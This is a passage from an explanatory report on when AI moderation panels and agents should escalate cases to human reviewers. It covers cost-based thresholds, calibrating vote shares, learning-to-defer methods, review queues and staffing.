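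The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a mistake and the cost of a review. This helps because few people can put a price on a wrongly removed post, but it's easier to ask them how many reviews they would pay for to prevent one (25 in this example). The ratio can also be used to check an existing threshold. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense if one mistake costs as much as ten reviews, and 0.5 makes sense if it costs as much as two. *LLM Performance Predictors* calculates the cost of a review by multiplying the reviewer's time by the hourly wage. If cases have to queue, that cost should also include the delay.

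### Reviewers who make mistakes

If the reviewer is right with probability q, escalating costs 2 + 50 × (1 − q). That is less than 50 × (1 − p) when

p < q − 2/50

With q = 0.95, the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.91. Acting on an answer with a 93% chance of being right costs 3.5 on average. Sending it to a perfect reviewer would cost 2, but sending it to this reviewer costs 4.5 on average, so the system should now act without review. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same formula for a weak AI model that can hand its work to a stronger one.

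The right value for q is the reviewer's accuracy on the cases that the system escalates, which are usually the harder ones. In Shaikh's test on programming tasks, the stronger model solved 81% of all tasks but only 56% of those the weaker model had failed. Human reviewers are probably less accurate on hard cases too, though they may know things that the panel doesn't. If reviewers are right on only 60% of the posts that split the panel 3–2, the threshold for those posts is 0.56. If the panel gets 62% of them right, it should decide them itself despite the split.

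Ding found an example of this in a simulated system of AI models that passed questions with low agreement to the more expensive GPT-4.1. The system got at most 36% right, while GPT-4.1 mini got 40% right by answering every question itself. Passing questions on didn't help because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini.

### When one kind of mistake is worse

The rule so far gives every mistake the same cost. Let r be the probability that a post breaks the rules, and suppose that a wrongful removal costs 20, a wrongly kept post 50 and a review 2. With a perfect reviewer, the expected costs are:

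- 50 × r for keeping the post
- 20 × (1 − r) for removing it
- 2 for a review

Keeping a post has a lower expected loss than a review when r is below 2/50 = 0.04, and removing it has a lower expected loss than a review when r is above 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. Posts in between go to the reviewer. The system therefore needs to be more certain to keep a post (96%) than to remove one (90%).

If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of post, a review costs 2 + 0.05 × (50r + 20(1 − r)), or 3 + 1.5r. The range of r that goes to the reviewer shrinks to about 0.06 to 0.79.

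These costs also change a consensus design. When no reviewer is available, removing a post has a lower expected cost than keeping it if 20 × (1 − r) < 50 × r, so the system should remove any post with r above 20/70 = 0.29. It would then remove many posts that are probably harmless. A platform might accept that for threats of violence. If it wouldn't accept that for political opinions, a wrongful removal there costs more than 20, and the operator should raise that number.

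### Turning a vote share into a probability

These rules need a probability, but a panel produces votes. The operator can convert votes into probabilities by taking a random sample of labelled cases, grouping them by how the panel voted, and calculating the share of each group that violated the policy. On questions of value, the labels record what the policy's owner or a majority of trained reviewers decided.

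Suppose the five moderation agents voted on 1,000 labelled posts. The numbers in this table are invented, and the costs are the ones above.

| Votes to remove | Posts | Broke the rules | r | Cheapest action, perfect reviewer | Cheapest action, reviewer right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 15 | 3% | Keep | Keep |
| 1 | 150 | 21 | 14% | Review | Review |
| 2 | 80 | 28 | 35% | Review | Review |
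| 3 | 70 | 42 | 60% | Review | Review |
| 4 | 80 | 68 | 85% | Review | Remove |
| 5 | 120 | 114 | 95% | Remove | Remove |

With a perfect reviewer, the system escalates 380 posts, and reviews and mistakes together cost 1,630. With the 95% reviewer, it escalates 300 posts and the total is about 2,150. A plain majority vote with no reviewer costs 4,120. Requiring only two votes for removal reduces that to 3,760, so the same table can also improve a consensus design.

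Deferral does much better here because reviews are cheap. If a review cost 10, only the 80 posts with two votes to remove would be worth sending to a perfect reviewer. The total would be 3,520, barely better than the adjusted vote.

The vote share can be used as the probability, without any labelling, only if the shares are calibrated. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) requires this of every option, not only the winner. If the votes on each of 20 four-option questions split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the most popular option has to be right on 12 questions, the next on 4 and the other two on 2 each.

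Real vote shares can understate or overstate the chance that an answer is right. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, ran panels of agents on five tests with five patterns of communication. On school maths without communication, the vote share was too low because agents that were wrong gave different answers, so the right answer had a small but reliable lead. On a test of common misconceptions, where each agent passed its answer to the next, the share was too high because mistakes spread along the chain.

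Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. This expected calibration error averaged 18 percentage points when the raw vote share served as the confidence, and about 23 points when a language model was asked how confident the panel should be.

Standard corrections reduced the error to between 7 and 8 points. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from vote share to probability, and isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down. Both need labelled cases and leave the cases in almost the same order. An operator can therefore use them to decide where to put the threshold, but they can't make the vote share better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC stayed between 0.72 and 0.73.

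Huang and colleagues got it to 0.84, with a calibration error of 5.6 points, by also taking into account which agents had communicated and which tend to fail on the same questions. Their results also give a reason to recalibrate after any change in how agents communicate. An older method based on features of the disagreement had an error of 7 points on familiar communication patterns and 16 on one missing from its training data.

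Raw agreement can still help rank cases. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between models was the best of its scores for ranking claims about cause and effect. Combining agreement with other signals may help. On 50 science questions, Ding averaged the rankings from three signals: GPT-4.1 mini's agreement with itself, its stated confidence, and the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was right. The calibration error was 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement alone, but a sample of 50 questions is weak evidence.

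Calibration matters most for unanimous cases, because their raw vote share is always 100% and so never falls below the threshold. Liu's four-model panel was right on only 70% of its unanimous MMLU-Pro answers, so with a threshold of 0.91, all of those questions should go to a reviewer.

### How exact the probabilities need to be

In the invented sample, 15 of the 500 posts with no votes to remove broke the rules, or 3% (95% confidence interval about 1.8% to 4.9%). That interval includes 4%, the cut-off for keeping a post when the reviewer is perfect, so even with 500 posts we can't be sure that keeping them is cheaper than reviewing them.

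Near the threshold, a small error in the estimated probability adds little to the average cost. If the true probability of error is 4.9%, keeping a post costs 2.45 on average, compared with 2 for a review. Shaikh proves more generally that, when the threshold is set where acting and escalating cost the same, the average extra cost per case is at most the error cost times the average error in the probabilities. If an error costs 50 and the probabilities are off by 0.02 on average, the extra cost is at most 1 per case. If they're off by 0.10, it can reach 5, which is more than the cost of two reviews.

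Shaikh also points out that a low calibration error isn't enough. A system that gives every case the same probability, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate hard cases from easy ones. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate cases. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

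A threshold can also be set without probabilities. *LLM Performance Predictors* tests thresholds on labelled cases held out of training and picks the one with the lowest cost. Each escalation uses a review, but it prevents an error only if the answer was wrong. This method works with any score that tends to be higher for right answers. However, the operator has to repeat the search whenever the costs change, whereas with a table of probabilities they only have to redo a subtraction.

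### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

Chow's rule for pattern recognition is the perfect-reviewer rule with the cost of an error set to 1. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises it as giving each rejection a constant cost c and letting the machine answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. With c = 2/50, the threshold is again 0.96.

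A constant penalty for rejecting a case doesn't account for who receives it or how well they can judge it. In 2018 Madras and colleagues added the human expert's own decisions to the calculation and called the result learning to defer. If review itself carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right on that case. For example, a reviewer who speaks the language of a post may be nearly certain about it when the model's prediction is little better than a guess, and the reverse may be true for another post.

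Mozannar and Sontag train one model to make both choices. It has an output for each possible answer and one more for "defer", and the outputs add up to 1. Each training case comes with the right answer and the expert's answer. The quantity to minimise is

Loss = −log(output for the right answer) − E × log(output for "defer")

where E is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Every case pushes the model towards the right answer, and the cases that the expert got right also push it towards deferring.

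With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's output becomes its probability divided by (1 + e), where e is the expert's chance of being right. The output for "defer" becomes e/(1 + e). If the model's best answer has a probability of 0.7 and the expert is right 90% of the time on such cases, the two outputs are 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47. The output for "defer" is larger, so the case goes to the expert, as it should, because the expert is more likely to be right. Researchers call a loss with this property consistent.

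A builder could instead train the model first and compare its confidence with the expert's afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to fit all the cases. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert handles the larger one perfectly. A simple model trained alone on both groups fits neither well. If the model is trained together with the deferral rule, the larger group can go to the expert and the model can fit the smaller one.

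Most operators of a panel can't retrain the commercial models in it, but they can use a two-stage version, which keeps the models fixed and learns only when to defer. Each training case still needs the panel's answer, the reviewer's answer and the right answer, and few platforms will have the right answer for a large number of cases.

### Choosing between several experts

A platform may have several kinds of experts, such as general moderators, native speakers and lawyers. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) give the model one extra output for each expert. Each expert has a separate cost, for example a fixed fee plus a penalty for errors.

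A single threshold on the panel's confidence can't determine which reviewer should get a case. Suppose an error costs 50, a general moderator charges 2 and a lawyer charges 10. On an ordinary insult, the panel is right 80% of the time, the moderator 95% and the lawyer 99%. The expected cost is 10 for acting on the panel's answer, 4.5 for asking the moderator and 10.5 for asking the lawyer, so the case should go to the moderator. On a possible threat that raises a difficult legal question, the panel is right 60% of the time, the moderator 70% and the lawyer still 99%. The expected costs are then 20, 17 and 10.5, so the case should go to the lawyer.

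Much of the work since then has focused on better guarantees for training. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) designed training losses for deferring to several experts. Unlike with earlier losses, minimising one of these finds a model that assigns every case with zero deferral loss, if the chosen type of model includes one. Their results cover joint training and, under some conditions, the two-stage version that suits a fixed panel. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses a common practical difficulty, where a few experts are the best choice for most cases.

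*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for also learning what information to send to the expert. Extra information is worth sending if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. If reading the whole thread lowers a moderator's error rate from 10% to 4%, and an error costs 50, the expected loss falls by 3, so the thread is worth sending if doing so costs less than 3.

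A system has to choose the expert and the information together. Suppose expert A has a loss of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and expert B has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is A without the information. But Montreuil and colleagues show that one natural way of training, which multiplies a training loss for each choice, can rank A by a blend of its two losses. A then scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40, so the system picks B because A does badly with information that the system would never have given it. Their own method avoids this. On two datasets, it had the lowest average loss at every price they tried, provided that all the information was available during training.

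### Setting a threshold that guarantees agreement with people

An operator who can't quantify the harm from mistakes can choose an acceptable error rate instead. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for this. The task was to judge which of two AI-written texts is better, and a judgment counted as correct if it matched the human choice, or the majority choice when several people had judged the same pair. The operator picks a target, such as 90% agreement, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. The method then uses a few hundred cases with human labels to find a confidence threshold.

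It starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step it calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for bad luck in the sample. Here is an invented run with a 90% target:

- At a threshold of 0.95, the model answers 100 cases and disagrees with people on 4. If the true rate were above 7.8%, so few disagreements would turn up less than one time in ten. The bound is 7.8%, so the search continues.
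- At 0.90, it answers 200 cases and disagrees on 12. The bound is about 9%, and the search continues.
- At 0.85, it answers 300 cases and disagrees on 25. The observed rate is 8.3%, which looks fine, but the bound is about 11%. The search stops, and the threshold stays at 0.90.

The method guarantees, with a probability of at least 90%, that the model will agree with people on at least 90% of the future cases it answers. It assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample from the same source as the future ones, and that disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls.

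Jung and colleagues used three models in sequence. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, judged first and passed the cases it was unsure about to GPT-3.5, which passed its own uncertain cases to GPT-4. If GPT-4 was also unsure, the system gave no answer. No people were involved, but an operator could send these unanswered cases to a person. Each model had its own threshold, based on the cases that earlier models passed on, and was allotted a third of the allowed 10% chance of failure.

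Each model imitated five annotators, using five example judgments for each, and the system averaged the resulting probabilities to get that model's confidence score. On one set of chatbot answers, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.22 to about 0.10.

The table shows how often each method met its target in 1,000 random divisions of the data into labelled cases and test cases. The baselines use GPT-4 alone.

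| Method | Summaries, target 90%: coverage | Summaries: target met | Chatbot answers, target 85%: coverage | Chatbot answers: target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Threshold from the observed disagreement rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

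On chatbot answers, thresholds set by treating the confidence score as a probability almost never met the target. Thresholds chosen from the observed rate met it about half the time, as expected of a method that aims exactly at the target and leaves no margin for chance variation.

These models are long out of date, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which model is used. A better model or confidence score raises coverage. The system tended to withhold answers on cases where people disagreed. On average, 82% of human annotators sided with the majority on the cases it left unanswered, compared with 90% on the others. When Jung and colleagues set the threshold on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, it still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Switching chatbots is a fairly mild change, though, and a wave of new slang or a coordinated campaign could break the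 guarantee.

Average accuracy over all the answered cases can also be acceptable even when some of them should have gone to a person. In the invented run, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 added 100 cases, of which 92 were right. Lowering it to 0.85 would have added 100 more, of which 87 were right. The cost rule applies to each added group separately. With a threshold of 0.91, it would accept the group that was 92% right and escalate the group that was 87% right, even if the average over all 300 cases were acceptable.

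### Letting the agent decide when to escalate

Some systems have no explicit threshold and let the agent choose whether to act or ask. In work from April 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher.

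Each prompt included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made its prediction, saw it again, and then chose between acting on it and escalating. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, and treated that level as the model's threshold.

The next table compares these thresholds with 75%, the best threshold when a mistake costs four times as much as a review. The last column gives the cost ratio that would justify each model's threshold, calculated from the same formula.

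| Model | Threshold | Distance from 75% | Cost of a mistake, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | −22 points | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | −19 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | +6 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | +10 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | +16 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | +17 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | over +25 | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | over +25 | none |

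A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The prompts behind these figures didn't mention costs, so a model whose threshold wasn't 75% wasn't violating an instruction. An operator who replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would enormously change the amount of work sent to people, and couldn't predict this from the models' names or sizes. The thresholds are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to fairly noisy data.

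The models also misjudged their own accuracy. Without the hint, their escalation rates implied an expected accuracy of 76% to 97%, depending on the model, but their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average only because it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some toxic comments.

The simplest correction was to add a sentence saying that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. The next table shows how often two of the models then made the better choice by that measure.

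| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then made the right choice almost every time, at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on tasks including the film task, which wasn't in its training data.

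But the prompt had to state the accuracy. Without it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and made the right choice about 84% of the time. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it the arithmetic but not how to judge its own answers. An operator who already knows the panel's accuracy for each split of the votes can do that arithmetic in a line of ordinary code, so there's little reason to leave the choice to an agent.

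In a side test on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, the six participating models escalated between 68% and 100% of cases. The hints made little difference for most of them. Such high rates are reassuring for questions of value, but a model that escalates almost everything isn't picking out the difficult cases.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent that investigates a fraud report or writes a program goes through many steps and can ask for help at any of them. If it hands over early, it saves the cost of finishing. Shaikh adds this to the formula. Let b be the current probability that the agent will succeed if it carries on to the end. It should hand over now instead of finishing alone when

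b < q − (cost of handing over)/(cost of an error) + (cost of finishing)/(cost of an error)

If a review costs 2, an error costs 50 and q = 0.95, the first two terms give 0.91 as before. If the remaining steps would cost 1, the threshold rises to 0.93. If they would cost 5, it rises to 1.01, so the agent should hand over the case even if it's sure to succeed. This is because handing over costs 4.5 in total, including the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes, while finishing costs 5.

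This formula tends to escalate too early because it allows only two choices, handing over now or never. An agent can also take one more step and then decide. That step may show whether the work is going well, and if it uses few resources, the information is worth waiting for. The optimal rule works backwards from the last step. At each point, it compares the expected loss from handing over now with the expected loss from taking one more step and then making the best choice.

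Shaikh simulated 40-step tasks with an agent that succeeded 60% of the time and a helper that succeeded 90% of the time. The simple formula set the first threshold at 0.83, and 62% of tasks went to the helper after a single step. Overall, it escalated 68% of tasks and got 93.4% of the answers right. The optimal rule kept its threshold below 0.1 until the last step, when the threshold rose to 0.75. It escalated 40% of tasks, got 96.0% right and used less computing. The advantage depends on the prices, and when steps are expensive, the optimal rule can also hand tasks over early.

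Neither rule helps when the agent is wrong and shows no sign of it. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks look exactly like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though more tasks needed help.

Shaikh then tried the idea on 257 small programming tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters worked on each task, and the system estimated its chance of success from how uncertain it was about each word it wrote. When the estimate fell below a fixed threshold, a model with 7 billion parameters took over. About 75% of the solutions were right, compared with 62% for the small model alone. The two models together wrote about as much text as the small model would have written alone, because the system cut off failing attempts, on average 29% of the way through. The saving in money is smaller than the amount of text suggests, since each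 word from the larger model costs more. The test used only one threshold, so it doesn't show whether the optimal rule is worth the added complexity on real tasks.

The helper was a model in both experiments. A person needs time to read what the agent has done so far, and the threshold should account for that time. A reviewer who takes over at step 30 may have more to read than one who takes over at step 3, but may also have more work to build on.

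### Steps that can't be undone

Waiting for more evidence is safe only while a reviewer can still repair what the agent has done. If the agent permanently deletes an account, pays out money or emails ten thousand customers, escalating later is too late to prevent the damage. The system has to decide whether to ask a person before it takes such a step, based on how much harm a mistake would do. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that an agent makes this kind of choice, usually without saying so, every time it calls a tool or commits a change.

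For serious actions, the cost formula can set a threshold too high to verify in practice. If a wrongful permanent deletion costs 5,000 and a review costs 2, the threshold is 0.9996. To show with 95% confidence that unanimous panels are that reliable, an operator would need about 7,500 labelled deletions with no mistakes. Hardly any operator has that many, so the practical answer is to keep a list of actions that always need a person's approval, however the agents vote.

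A threshold that looks strict for one step can be loose for a whole task. If an agent has a 96% chance of getting each step right and the errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps of a task right only 44% of the time. Before a step that can't be undone, the panel should therefore check the work leading up to it as well as the step itself.

Making the step reversible is often cheaper. A platform can hide a post for 30 days before deleting it, and a payment system can hold a transfer overnight. If wrongly hiding a post costs 20 instead of 5,000, the threshold with a perfect reviewer drops to 0.90, and the panel can handle many of these cases alone. When a step can't be made reversible, it helps to put it as late in the task as possible, so the agent has gathered most of its evidence before a person has to approve the step.

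## Fitting escalation to the number of reviewers

A platform that judges a million cases a day and escalates 5% of them sends 50,000 cases a day to people. At one minute each, reviewing them takes about 833 hours, which requires 119 people working seven hours each. If cases arrive every day and each reviewer works five days a week, the platform needs to employ about 167 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

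At a million posts a day, each percentage point of escalation adds 10,000 daily reviews, which require 24 more reviewers. Each extra minute per case adds another 119 reviewers. A threshold can minimise the calculated cost and still be impossible to staff. In the invented sample of 1,000 posts, the lowest-cost rule with a perfect reviewer escalated 38% of posts. At a million posts a day, that rule would need about 905 reviewers.

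A team just big enough for an average day is also too small. If the escalation rate rises to 6% for one day, 10,000 cases are left over, and 119 reviewers who are already fully occupied can never clear them. Ten more reviewers would clear them in under three days.

### What reviewers and models cost

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, with separate prices for the text a model reads (input) and writes (output). In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed the model of that name at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's prices for its GPT-6 models ranged from $0.10 to $10 for input and from $0.50 to $50 for output.

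The next table shows what a panel of five agents would cost at those prices if each agent read 2,000 tokens (the policy, the post and its thread) and wrote 300.

| Model for all five agents | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Panel, per case | Panel, per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 17.5 cents | $175,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 14 cents | $140,000 |
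| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | 3.5 cents | $35,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.2 cents | $1,750 |

Reviewers' wages vary a lot between countries, but if a reviewer costs the platform $20 an hour in total, a one-minute review costs 33 cents and 50,000 reviews a day cost about $16,700. That is nearly ten times the cost of the Luna panel but an eighth of the cost of the Fable panel.

With the cheapest model, human review is the main expense. Lowering the escalation rate by one percentage point saves about $3,300 a day, more than the whole panel costs, so it makes sense to give the agents more context or run them again before calling a person. With the most expensive models, the panel costs more than the reviewers. Replacing Luna with Fable adds about $138,000 a day, far more than the platform spends on reviewers, so the switch can only pay for itself by preventing mistakes. If a mistake costs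 as much as 25 reviews, or $8.33, the switch has to prevent about 16,600 mistakes a day to break even, or 1.7 for every 100 cases.

The length of the answers affects cost as much as the choice of model. If each Fable agent reasons at length and writes 3,000 tokens instead of 300, the panel costs 68 cents per case, twice as much as the review. Repeated text costs less, because Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text stored from an earlier request. If 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens are the same policy every time, the original cost of 14 cents falls to about 8 cents.

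Model prices can also change suddenly. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported a cut of roughly 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. GPT-6 Luna now costs half that or less. An operator that worked out the right mix of agents and reviewers a year ago should recalculate it.

### When cases have to queue

The basic cost formula assigns the same cost to every review, but a review costs more when a case has to wait for it. In October 2026, researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, published a model that includes the queue (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, *To Defer or Not to Defer?*). The model assigns a cost to each wrong answer the system accepts, each review, and each round a case spends in the queue. A round is long enough for one new case to arrive.

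In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The reviewers had a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round. Without the queue, the system would escalate a case if the AI's chance of being right was below 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. With the queue, it should escalate a case only if the AI's chance of being wrong, times the penalty for an error, exceeds the combined penalties for the review and the waiting that the case causes.

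Suppose three cases are already waiting. The reviewers have to finish those three and the new one, which takes 4/0.35 = 11.4 rounds on average. The model doesn't count the round in which a case arrives, so the new case is counted as waiting 10.4 rounds, for a penalty of 0.31. Adding the penalty for the review brings the total for escalating to 0.56, so the threshold is 0.44. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

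| Cases already waiting | Rounds of waiting charged | Cost of escalating | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

These figures assume that no more cases join the queue. If more do, a case also delays those that join after it, which lowers the threshold further. The delay lasts until the queue next empties, so a case that joins a long queue delays more later cases than one that joins a short queue. Saketos and colleagues prove that the threshold never rises as the backlog grows.

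The number of reviewers therefore limits how accurate the whole system can be. In one simulation with slightly different costs, the AI alone was right on 68% of cases. The whole system was right on 77% when reviewers had a 20% chance of finishing a case in each round, 89% when they had a 50% chance, and 99% when they could finish every case immediately.

The model assumes that reviewers are never wrong and that waiting is equally harmful for every case. In moderation, reviewers make mistakes, and a threat that stays visible for a day can do far more harm than an insult. A platform could estimate the harm of waiting separately for each type of case and review the most urgent cases first.

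A threshold that moves with the queue also treats identical cases differently. The same post may go to a human reviewer at four in the morning but only to the panel at the evening peak. That may be the best use of reviewers' limited time, but it's hard to defend to the person whose post came down in the evening. For decisions where equal treatment matters, a fixed threshold and a larger team may be worth the extra cost.

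### What ignoring the queue cost

Saketos and colleagues measured the value of watching the queue by comparing an algorithm that takes it into account with a version that doesn't. The second version escalates whenever a review seems worth its basic price, unless the queue is full. Both had to learn how reliable the AI was as they ran. The AI was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the cases were 50,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

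The next table shows how much more each version cost than the best possible policy, in a unit where one wrong answer costs 1.

| Chance of finishing a case per round | Watching the queue | Ignoring the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 8,605 |
| 35% | 39 | 3,074 |
| 50% | 31 | 585 |
| 70% | 30 | 285 |
| 100% | 42 | 42 |

With the slowest reviewers, ignoring the queue added a penalty of 0.17 per question, equivalent to about one extra wrong answer for every six questions. The two algorithms in the experiment that ignored the queue kept it full in 41% to 56% of rounds. When reviewers finished every case immediately, no queue formed, and the two versions in the table had the same penalty.

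The same comparison on nine combinations of model and test gave similar results. On eight of them, ignoring the queue multiplied the extra cost, meaning the cost above that of the best policy, by between 24 and 450. Total cost grew by much less. On the ninth, school maths with Qwen3-4B, the extra cost only doubled. The AI was right 95% of the time there, so few questions needed a reviewer. The queues were simulated and the "reviewers" were answer keys, so the size of the effect on a real team could be quite different.

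A full queue also means that reviewers may not see the most uncertain cases. The system has to accept the AI's answer on whatever arrives next, however doubtful, while reviewers work through earlier cases, including some that were only slightly uncertain. Raising the uncertainty threshold for escalation as the queue fills, and lowering it as the queue empties, keeps room for the most uncertain cases.

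### Learning only from escalated cases

A system that learns from its reviewers receives correct answers only for the cases it escalates, which Saketos and colleagues call selective feedback. This makes a failure to escalate much harder to correct than an unnecessary escalation.

Suppose a moderation panel encounters a new kind of slang, and its answers on such posts are right 60% of the time. The system escalates the first post, and there is a 60% chance that the reviewer confirms the panel's answer. If that happens, a system that uses observed averages estimates the panel's accuracy at 100% and stops escalating. Unless a few more such posts are already in the queue, no reviewer will see another one, and the estimate will stay at 100%. If the reviewer instead overturns the first answer, the estimate is too low, but the system keeps escalating and later reviews correct it.

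The experiments included a greedy algorithm that trusts its averages in this way. In 100 runs with one small model on competition maths, its extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658, although the runs differed only in chance events, such as which questions came first. The runs that escalated least had the highest extra cost in all nine combinations of model and test.

The remedy is to use a pessimistic estimate instead of the average. The AI answers each question 20 times, and the algorithm, called KL-PBD, groups the questions by how many of the answers agree. It then repeats these steps:

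1. For each group, count the finished reviews and how many confirmed the AI's answer.
2. Calculate the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with that record. With no reviews, this is zero.
3. Use these low estimates to calculate the threshold for the current backlog.
4. Escalate the new case if its group's low estimate is below the threshold.

In a run of 100,000 cases, a group whose 20 reviews all confirmed the AI has a low estimate of 0.50. The estimate rises to 0.76 after 50 confirmations in a row and 0.87 after 100, so one lucky answer isn't enough to exempt a group from review. Operators should expect many reviews at the start, when every group's low estimate is zero, though the backlog still limits how many cases the algorithm sends.

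Saketos and colleagues prove that the average extra cost per case shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. A bolder version had the lowest extra cost in all six main experiments, as little as a quarter of the cautious version's. How cautious it is depends on the ratio of cases that have arrived in a group to cases that people have reviewed. With 1,000 arrivals and 20 confirmed reviews, the low estimate is 0.82, so the system stops escalating that group much sooner. If 9,000 more cases arrive without any review, the estimate falls to 0.73, which may be low enough to send another case to a person.

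Another shortcut skips the learning and treats the share of matching answers as the probability of being right. This worked about as well as the cautious algorithm on the maths tests. On the medical questions, its extra cost was 20 to 65 times that of the bolder version, because agreement there was nearly uninformative. Even when all 20 of Qwen3-4B's answers matched, they were right only 79% of the time.

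The algorithm assumes that each group's accuracy never changes. In practice, a new coded slur can make the system less accurate on a group of posts after it has stopped escalating them. Appeals would reveal some of these mistakes, but only wrongful removals, because authors don't appeal when a platform leaves their posts up.

Random checks of accepted cases are a simple protection, and one person can review 400 a day in less than seven hours. If the error rate on accepted cases rises from 2% to 5%, the expected number of mistakes in the sample rises from 8 to 20, enough to raise an alarm. But a language that accounts for 0.5% of posts would get only two of the 400 checks, so the operator should sample small groups more heavily.

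### Assigning cases to different reviewers

So far, we have assumed that any reviewer can take any case. In practice, reviewers have different skills and can each handle a limited number of cases a day, so giving each case to the best reviewer for it may be the wrong choice. Suppose reviewers A and B each have time for one more case. On the first case, A is right 95% of the time and B 90%. On the second, A is right 90% of the time and B 60%. A is better at both, but should take the second case, because B is much more likely to get that one wrong and is nearly as good as A on the first.

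If A takes the first case, B has to take the second, and together they make 0.45 mistakes on average. If B takes the first and A the second, they make 0.20. It is better to give the first case to B, the weaker reviewer, because A's skill makes more difference on the second.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for assigning fraud alerts to a model or to human analysts. One model estimates the chance that a transaction is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly. An optimisation program then divides the cases among the first model and the analysts to minimise the total expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit.

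Earlier methods for several experts usually need every expert's answer to every training case, which few companies have. This method needs only one analyst's decision per case, which ordinary work already produces. It also applies workload limits when it assigns cases rather than during training, so the company doesn't have to retrain it when someone is ill or a new shift starts. Some earlier methods set a fixed penalty for using each reviewer, which discourages overuse but can't guarantee that a person with time for 100 cases gets no more than 100.

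Alves and colleagues train the fraud model on all the cases, including those it will probably pass to people. The joint training Mozannar and Sontag propose can work better when staffing is steady, but if half the analysts are away, a jointly trained model has to decide cases it never learned to handle.

In the experiments, the system reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. The nine analysts were simulated, because large public datasets with decisions from several real experts are scarce. Real analysts get tired, change their habits and learn from each other, so 8.4% is at best a rough guide to the reduction they would see.

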